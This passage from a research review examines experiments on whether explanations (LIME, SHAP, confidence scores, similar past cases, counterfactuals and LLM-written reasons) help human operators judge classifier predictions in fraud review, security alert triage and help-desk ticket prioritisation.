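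loss = (3 × value of fraud approved + 0.8 × value of legitimate payments declined) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments).

They counted every escalated payment as correct but added 600 seconds for the senior colleague's work.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Loss | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
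| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

The score now made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it didn't significantly reduce the loss. Adding a real explanation didn't significantly improve accuracy or loss, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. For LIME, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The two fake explanations gave similar results to the real ones.

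The analysts nevertheless felt better informed with LIME. They were sure of their decision on 36% of payments, compared with 24% when they saw only the score, and they rated the available information as high quality for 68% of payments, compared with 54%. They rated the fake explanations much lower, so they could distinguish them from real ones, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions.

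Interviews suggest that three experienced people can use the same list differently. One analyst looked more carefully at an explanation only if such explanations had consistently matched their own experience. Another worked faster by ignoring explanations that made no sense. The third read the explanations carefully and checked them against the data, but expected to get faster as trust grew. An average over the three is a poor guide to how any one operator would behave.

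Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about long-term use. The analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP explanations before the other kinds and fake ones last, so practice may account for some of the differences in time. They also got no feedback between conditions. In live work, they regularly learn which payments they misjudged, and might learn from this when an explanation is worth reading. An operator would have less chance to do so, because operators rarely get such feedback on priority.

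### Which design changes account for the difference

Amarasinghe and colleagues present their result as dramatically different from that of the first experiment. They write that Jesus and colleagues had attributed a significant increase in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported in 2021 that the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. Neither experiment established that explanations improve accuracy. The experiments contradict each other most clearly on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in the first and raised it by almost 6 in the second.

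The share of fraud in the sample is an obvious suspect. One can check by recalculating the first experiment's accuracy for a queue with 15% fraud:

accuracy = 0.15 × fraud caught + 0.85 × (1 − legitimate payments declined).

This gives an accuracy of 77.0% for data only, 72.1% with the score, 80.5% with LIME, 78.1% with TreeInterpreter and 79.5% with SHAP. Accuracy is now higher with explanations than with data only, rather than lower, because the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments when they had explanations, and the large majority of payments are now legitimate. But the score still lowers accuracy by 5 points, so the change in proportions can't explain the contradiction by itself.

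The recalculation assumes that the analysts would have made the same decisions in a normal queue. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect they would not, since people used to seeing 15% fraud may judge badly when half the payments are fraudulent. Accuracy with the score alone may also have been low by chance, because the first experiment tested that condition on only 200 payments. Either way, an unusually poor result in that condition would make the explanations that followed look helpful. In the second experiment, accuracy with the score alone looked normal at 82.2%, and the apparent gain of 5 to 9 points from explanations shrank to between −1.3 and +1.0.

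Measuring money instead of accuracy also changes the ranking. LIME had the highest accuracy of all the conditions in the second experiment and the highest loss, although neither difference from the score alone was significant. An analyst who approved every payment would be 85% accurate, better than in any condition, and would catch no fraud. If all payments had the same value, the loss would be

(0.15 × 3) / (0.85 × 4) = 13.2%,

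worse than in any condition. Explanations may have made the analysts miss more fraud. They caught 49% of it with the score alone but only 30 to 41% with any kind of explanation, real or fake. With about 75 fraudulent payments per condition, chance could account for the gap with any one of the real explanations.

Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations. With the score, the analysts escalated 2.2% of payments instead of 5.9%. At an assumed 600 seconds per escalation, that saves an average of about 22 seconds per payment, out of a total saving of 28. The analysts themselves hardly read faster, so most of the benefit depends on that assumption. If a word list led an operator not to phone the payroll office, it would save time in the same way, at the risk of a wrong priority.

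### Choosing in advance when to trust the model

At a desk with thousands of tickets, checking every prediction may take more time than it saves. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested an alternative for moderating online comments. People choose keywords in advance. When a comment contains one of them and the model predicts that it is toxic, software reports it for action. The model's predictions have no effect on comments without a keyword.

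The experiment is relevant for its procedure, but its participants were 240 online workers, not moderators. Each searched a collection of comments and wrote at least ten rules. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, similar to those the model had learned from, and half with Reddit comments, on which it was much less accurate. One group saw only the model's predictions. A second also saw highlights of the words behind each prediction, and a third saw all this plus a list of the 15 words most often behind the predictions. The fourth group wrote plain keyword rules without a model. The highlights showed the words the model itself selected, which are the only words it bases its prediction on, so LIME wasn't involved.

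On both sites, the comments that software reported under the participants' rules were more often toxic than those the model would have reported alone. Combining keywords with the model also beat plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. The combination can help with a word like "you", which would catch many harmless comments as a plain keyword, because the model was good at detecting when "you" was part of a personal attack.

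Explanations did not improve the rules. People who saw the list of frequent words wrote rules faster, partly by copying words from it. On Reddit, their combined rules were significantly less precise than those of people who saw only predictions. One listed swear word reliably indicated an attack in Wikipedia comments, but Reddit users often swear without attacking anyone. A desk that bought a classifier trained on another company's tickets could have the same problem with a list of the classifier's most influential words.

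For tickets, a rule might let software assign priority 4 whenever the text contains "password reset" and the classifier predicts priority 4. Suppose 400 old tickets meet both conditions and experts agree with the label on 392. The rule is then right 98% of the time, above the 95% that Gupta's calculation requires when an error costs 20 times as much as a person's decision. Staff could write such rules without a queue waiting and check them against old tickets, whereas the workers in the experiment had no correct labels to check against. But a bad rule repeats its mistake on every matching ticket until somebody notices.

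Lai and colleagues mention that they once ran a version of their model on a Reddit forum, and the forum's moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments. The moderators didn't need explanations of individual predictions to notice the problem.

### Security alerts

Security analysts' work resembles ticket prioritisation, because they have to pick the few important alerts out of many. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* compares four explanation methods on alerts from the operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology. A neural network classified each alert as important or irrelevant from fields such as port numbers and how often the same kind of alert occurs. The researchers left out the alerts' readable text, so the explanations list fields rather than words.

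They computed scores for 2,000 alerts. DeepLIFT, which needs access to the inside of the network, did best on most of them:

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Change in the explanation between similar alerts (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Spread over many fields (lower is better) | 3.03 | 2.47 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
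| Analysts' five key fields found (higher is better) | 53% | 47% | 34% | 68% |

The faithfulness score measures whether the weights match the change in the model's output when some fields are replaced. The last row, which the researchers call reliability, measures plausibility and is the only one that involves analysts. The centre's staff named five fields they consider important, and the researchers counted how many of them were among each explanation's top five.

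The study did not test analysts' decisions. The test set would have left little room for improvement anyway, since the network misclassified only 15 of 4,000 alerts. Half of those 4,000 alerts were important and half were irrelevant, unlike in a real stream of alerts.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) measured how accurately people judged security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve students with a security background each classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms, with four alerts for each style of explanation. They were 65% accurate when they saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence. When they could also open a short written reason, they were 82% accurate and took less than a second longer per alert on average. Accuracy was 71% with the written reason but no confidence display, and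 78% with statements about what would change the recommendation.

The 17-point gain from adding a reason to a confidence display is far larger than anything Bansal and colleagues found with reviews, and it should be treated with caution. Rajhans, who works for a security vendor, acknowledges that the sample is small and the tasks simulated. The paper doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right, so readers can't tell whether the reasons helped people reject bad recommendations or just accept more recommendations overall. It notes that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, but gives no separate accuracy for analysts and students. The study also had no condition with a bare recommendation or with a list of weighted features like LIME's.

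Other recent work on alerts has relied on simulation. *ContextBuddy* (2025) reports that simulated analysts became more accurate when an assistant suggested what further information to collect. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) also bases its results on simulation and leaves an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners for future work. A simulated analyst accepts advice according to a rule the researchers wrote. Only the planned experiment, or one like it, could test whether a person near the end of a shift would read the advice at all.

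## Other information an operator can be shown

Instead of a word list, a tool could show the operator how likely the prediction is to be right, similar tickets from the past, reasons to choose a different priority, or a written explanation of the prediction. It could also hide the prediction until she has made up her own mind. Whatever it does should help her tell right predictions from wrong ones, which word lists have mostly failed to do in experiments.

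### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's confidence is usually the probability it gives to the predicted label. The classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 400 of 500 tickets with a confidence of 80% should have the correct label. A desk can check this by grouping old tickets by confidence and counting the correct predictions in each group.

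Besides being calibrated, confidence must be lower, on average, for wrong predictions than for right ones. A rule that puts every ticket in Lê and Ait Bachir's largest impact class, with that class's 94.7% share as the confidence, is perfectly calibrated, but it shows the same number on every ticket, so an operator can't use that number to tell which predictions are wrong.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether people make good use of confidence scores. They asked 72 online workers to judge, from eight details such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker answered first and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half the workers saw the model's confidence, worded as how many times out of ten it would be right. The researchers spread the 40 cases evenly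 over confidence levels from 50% to 100%, so the model was right on only 75% of them, compared with 65% for people alone.

The workers who saw the scores chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others chose it about equally often at every confidence level. But the final answers of those who saw the scores were not significantly more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who did worse than the model at every confidence level, so anyone who rejected a doubtful prediction was likely to replace it with a worse guess. When confidence was high, people seldom disagreed with the model anyway, so extra trust changed few answers.

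An operator may be able to judge a ticket's priority more accurately than the classifier if she can get information beyond the ticket's text. Suppose the classifier is right on 55% of the tickets to which it gives a confidence of 55%. If she would get only 50% of them right by reading the text, she would make more errors than the classifier by overruling it. But if she could get 90% of them right by phoning the payroll office, a low confidence score would help her decide when to call.

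In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a chart of Shapley values, the numbers that SHAP estimates. People again chose the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level, and were no more accurate than people without the chart. Only nine people saw the chart, and the researchers compared them with nine who had seen confidence scores and nine who had seen neither. The result is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the larger experiments on word highlights.

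A tool that predicts one of four priorities could show the probability of each. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this kind of display on two tasks, with 20 people per group. On logic questions from the American law-school admission test, people who saw the probabilities were 47.0% accurate, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the predicted answer. On visual puzzles, the group that saw the probabilities had the highest accuracy of any group, 60.5%, but it was not significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the prediction.

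Cohen and colleagues also recalculated the puzzle results with software using the same probabilities to choose between answers. Their rule accepted the model's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy rose to 69.5%. They applied the rule afterwards to the same responses, so it needs a fresh test, but the result suggests that confidence may be more useful for choosing which tickets a person decides than for display beside every ticket.

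### A percentage that isn't a probability

Lê and Ait Bachir wanted a confidence percentage that starts from zero and requires no further training, so they chose the margin between the model's two highest raw outputs, called logits:

score = 100 × (y₁ − y₂) / (|y₁| + |y₂|).

The usual way to turn logits into probabilities is the softmax function, which divides e^y for each label by the sum of e^y over all labels. With two labels, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + e^(y₂ − y₁)), so it depends only on the gap between the logits. The margin score also depends on where they lie relative to zero:

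| Two highest logits | Margin score | Probability of the top label, if there are only two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 100% | 55% |
| 5 and −5 | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 2 and 1 | 33% | 73% |
| 12 and 11 | 4% | 73% |
| 20 and 10 | 33% | over 99.9% |

The score is 100% whenever the highest logit is positive and the second-highest is negative, however close they are. For example, with five urgency classes, a top logit of 0.1 and four others of −0.1 give a score of 100%, but the top label's probability is 23%. Adding 10 to logits of 2 and 1 cuts the score from 33% to 4% without changing any probability. Multiplying the original logits by 10 leaves the score at 33% but raises the top label's probability to almost 100%.

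These examples show that the score can mislead, but not how often it does. On real tickets, the logits may stay in a range where a higher score usually means a higher chance of being right. Lê and Ait Bachir don't report a test of this, although their results would allow one. Their table of urgency predictions contains 1,443 errors among 5,717 tickets, and if the score works, most of those errors should be among the tickets with the lowest scores. Running the same check on softmax probabilities would show whether the margin score is any better than this standard method, which also needs no further training. Without such a check, an operator has no reason to assume that a prediction with a score of 90% has a 90% chance of being right.

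### Similar tickets from the past

An operator who doubts a prediction might want to know what happened with similar tickets. *Combining deep ensemble learning and explanation for intelligent ticket management* (Zicari, Folino and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system for customer-support tickets that is meant to help operators recognize wrong predictions and analysts improve the model. A later article by the same four researchers, *An Explainable Deep Ensemble Framework for Intelligent Ticket Management* (Folino, Guarascio and colleagues, 2023), shows what the system's explanations look like.

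The system combines several neural networks and produces two displays. One highlights the ticket's most influential words according to LIME. The other shows a word cloud for each class, made from the words in the most similar old tickets. To find those tickets, the system compares lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each ticket.

Folino and colleagues tested the system on text messages and short chats from a phone company's customers, and on about 50,000 emailed tickets from customers of the company Endava. It scored higher on F1, AUC and a third measure than the other classifiers they tried. They checked the explanations by generating the two displays for tickets and examining the results. They describe no test with operators, so they have no measurements to support their claim that the explanations help operators recognize errors.

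Folino and colleagues give the example of a ticket that the system labelled critical. LIME's most influential words included "server", "connection", "password", "tester" and "sent". They say these words clearly confirm that the model focuses on relevant concepts, and that a word cloud from the 40 nearest tickets supports this. "Server" and "connection" are plausible signs of a serious fault, but "sent" could appear in almost any email, and "tester" may only describe somebody's job. If past tickets from testers happened to be critical, the link between "tester" and critical priority would be spurious.

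The model determines which tickets count as similar, so the word cloud is not independent evidence. If the model gives a lot of weight to "tester", the nearest tickets will tend to contain "tester", and the word will appear in the cloud whether or not it is a good reason for the predicted priority. A better check would be to replace "tester" with "colleague" in the ticket and ask for a new prediction.

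Some evidence supports showing examples. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarizes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one using tabular data and one using text, in which non-experts saw either highlighted features or similar cases. Only the similar cases improved overall performance. In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, showing two similar reviews also raised participants' accuracy above what it was with the predicted label alone, though by slightly less than shading words did.

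For this purpose, whole tickets would probably be more useful than a word cloud. Suppose the tool shows three old tickets about an offline payroll printer, with final priorities of 4, 2 and 1. In the first, one clerk used another printer. In the second, payday was the next day, and in the third, the print server had failed. The operator would see at once that the text doesn't settle the priority, and she would know what to ask. Three tickets that all had priority 4 would be less helpful, since they might all have been misjudged in the same way. The desk should therefore show how each case ended as well as the priority it got on arrival.

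### The case for a second label

An operator can be shown reasons for the second-ranked label as well as the predicted one. In Softtech's "telegram" case, the word list for the second-ranked team pointed to the right answer. Confusion between two labels is also common in priority prediction. Of the 1,443 wrong urgency predictions in Lê and Ait Bachir's table, 831 (58%) mix up the second and third of the five classes (numbered 1 and 2 in the table, which counts from 0). If the model usually ranks one of these classes second when it predicts the other, a display with reasons for both would often include the right one.

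People don't necessarily benefit, though. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, LIME highlights for both labels were no better than the confidence score alone. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report more encouraging results in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates to judge an LLM's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them couldn't solve themselves. Each group had 25 people, who saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

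| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| A summary of the LLM's reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues' figures show that both the summary and the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. This contradicts their claim that only the arguments for and against did so. People accepted the fewest wrong answers with the arguments for and against, but with about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of about 21 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The result is promising and needs a larger experiment.

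In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people saw LLM-written arguments for each of two possible answers, which is closer to choosing between two priorities. When the LLM's own guess was wrong, they were more accurate than people without the arguments. The researchers had not planned this analysis, though. The gain also isn't enough to show that the arguments help, since people who became more suspicious of everything would also do better when the guess is wrong.

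### What would have changed the prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the ticket that would change its label, such as "without the word 'urgent', the priority would be medium". Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give the formal definition. The counterfactual x′ for a text x is the solution to

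minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where f(x) is the predicted label and d measures how far apart two texts are, for instance by the number of words deleted.

With a cut-off of 0.5 for "high", deleting "urgent" from the payroll ticket lowers the made-up classifier's probability from 0.90 to 0.40 and changes the label. Deleting any other single word leaves it at 0.60 or more, so "urgent" is the only one-word counterfactual. An operator can understand this counterfactual without interpreting a weight, and one query to the classifier is enough to verify it. If her desk ignores what senders write in the subject line, it also gives her a good reason to look at the ticket more closely.

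Finding a counterfactual can be slow. For a ticket with 40 distinct words, deleting each word in turn takes 40 predictions, or 32 seconds at Lê and Ait Bachir's speed. Testing all 780 pairs of words would take more than ten minutes. If "outage", "server down" and "nobody can log in" are each enough for a high priority, deleting one or two of these phrases leaves the priority high, so the tool has to search further.

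Correct predictions have counterfactuals too, so the operator still has to judge whether the word that changes the prediction is a good reason for it. For example, a ticket about a real outage may well drop to medium priority when the word "outage" is removed. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, seeing edits that would change the prediction did not detectably help students predict a text classifier's output. Rajhans reported better results for counterfactual statements with security alerts, but did not give the share of recommendations that were correct.

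A counterfactual about a missing fact might help more. The tool can read such counterfactuals from the priority matrix without a search. If the model predicts high urgency and a single affected user, the tool can display "priority 3, but 2 if several people are affected and 1 if the whole system is". This statement is exact, and it shows the operator which fact to check, which she can do with a phone call.

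LLMs can write fluent counterfactuals, but these don't always change the model's label. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten open models to label film reviews and pairs of sentences, then to edit each text so that their own label would change. They gave each edited text back to the same model to check. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers told a model to identify the key evidence first, its edits were smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important, but they changed the label less reliably and so described the model's behavior less well.

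*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a related trade-off on tabular data. When researchers asked leading LLMs for a counterfactual, it nearly always changed the prediction but altered far more than necessary. When they asked for the smallest possible change, the edit usually failed to change the prediction. For a ticket, an explanation such as "if the coffee machine were broken instead, this would be low priority" could be true but too far from the original ticket to be useful. A tool can at least catch edits that don't change the prediction by running each edited ticket through the classifier before displaying it.

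### Deciding before seeing the prediction

A desk can also leave the explanation as it is and change when the operator sees it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely study individual explanations but form a general opinion of how good the AI is. They tested three ways to make people think first. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Another had to click a button to see the suggestion, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it.

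The 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. All groups with AI help also saw an explanation. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the researchers combined them. These are the results for finding the right ingredient:

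| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The reduction in over-reliance is substantial, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve either. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, so the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. People rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. This trade-off could still be worthwhile for a support desk whose main concern is outages with a low predicted priority.

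Participants rated the think-first designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but not more difficult. People who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy mental effort. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, people who enjoy it improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. The others went from 3% to 6%, but this change was not significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient to replace.

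An operator who decides before seeing the prediction has to do the whole job on every ticket. At the 30 seconds per ticket that Aktas and Yilmaz estimated for IsBank's clerks, 380 tickets a day would take over three hours, and the prediction would save none of that time. A desk could have operators decide first only on tickets with low-confidence predictions, plus a small random sample of the rest. The sample would also provide independent labels for testing and retraining the classifier. If operators always see the prediction first, the desk can't tell whether an accepted label reflects their judgement or the classifier's.

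### Reasons written by a language model

An LLM could explain the payroll ticket in a sentence, such as "High priority, because the office can't print payslips." LIME couldn't give this explanation, because it only weights words that appear in the ticket, and the ticket doesn't mention payslips. The LLM may have reasonably inferred the problem with payslips or made it up.

The weights in LIME's local surrogate depend on how the classifier behaves, even if they describe it imperfectly. An LLM instead generates a reason from the ticket and the label, with no guarantee that the reason matches what led to the label. If a separate LLM explains a fine-tuned transformer's prediction, the LLM has no information about the transformer unless someone supplies it. An LLM can also explain its own label incorrectly. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) checks for this with a variant of LIME, comparing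 the words that influenced an LLM's decision with those that influenced its explanation.

People seem to overestimate how much such explanations teach them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Palod and colleagues found a similar gap. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. That was more than for any other format, even though a different LLM had written the arguments afterwards.

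An oddly argued explanation might help an operator spot a wrong prediction. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) reports a pattern that seems to support this. DeepSeek-R1 classified film reviews, news articles and short descriptions, and explained each label. Patil used a linear word-count model to determine which words were evidence for or against a label. Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned more words that were evidence against the chosen label than explanations of correct predictions did.

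The pattern may be less informative than it sounds. In one passage, Patil defines "against" relative to the label the linear model predicted. If the LLM chose a different label, it would naturally cite words that count against the linear model's choice. The comparison also relies on an outside model, so it doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful to DeepSeek-R1. Nobody tried to use the pattern to find errors.

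Researchers who measure people's decisions usually find that written reasons increase reliance on the AI without improving accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes an experiment in which 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether somebody had a high income. Adding written reasons to the AI's prediction did not significantly change their accuracy. With neutral reasons, people followed the AI significantly more often, and an exploratory analysis suggests that this increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The most persuasive reasons also slowed people down, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

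*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) found a similar effect with LLMs in place of people. The LLMs had to flag predictions on unfamiliar data as unreliable, and their accuracy fell from 30% to 15% when they also read a written explanation. This result suggests caution in using one LLM to check another's reasons, but it can't replace a test with operators.

Cohen and colleagues report both a disappointing result and the best result for written reasons. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after also seeing an explanation, which was either an LLM's reason or a heatmap. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the answer and 48.8% with the explanation added. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

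On the law-school questions, by contrast, people shown reasons written by ChatGPT-5 were 72.5% accurate, compared with 48.5% for people shown only the prediction and 60% for the model itself. They accepted 89.2% of the model's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, while people shown only the prediction accepted 62.5% and corrected 27.5%. Reasons written by experts helped less, with an accuracy of 55.5%. The groups had only 20 people each. The paper also prints identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so at least one of them may be a copying mistake. Even so, a gain of 24 percentage points in accuracy is hard to dismiss.

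The type of task may explain the difference. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the reasoning against the text and find where it fails. This fits the argument that explanations help when they make checking easier. A ticket often lacks the decisive fact. If an LLM writes that the whole payroll office is waiting, the operator can't confirm this from "payroll printer offline", however clear the sentence is. She could check the explanation if the tool linked the claim to a record of who uses the printer, or if it wrote instead that the number of people affected isn't in the ticket.
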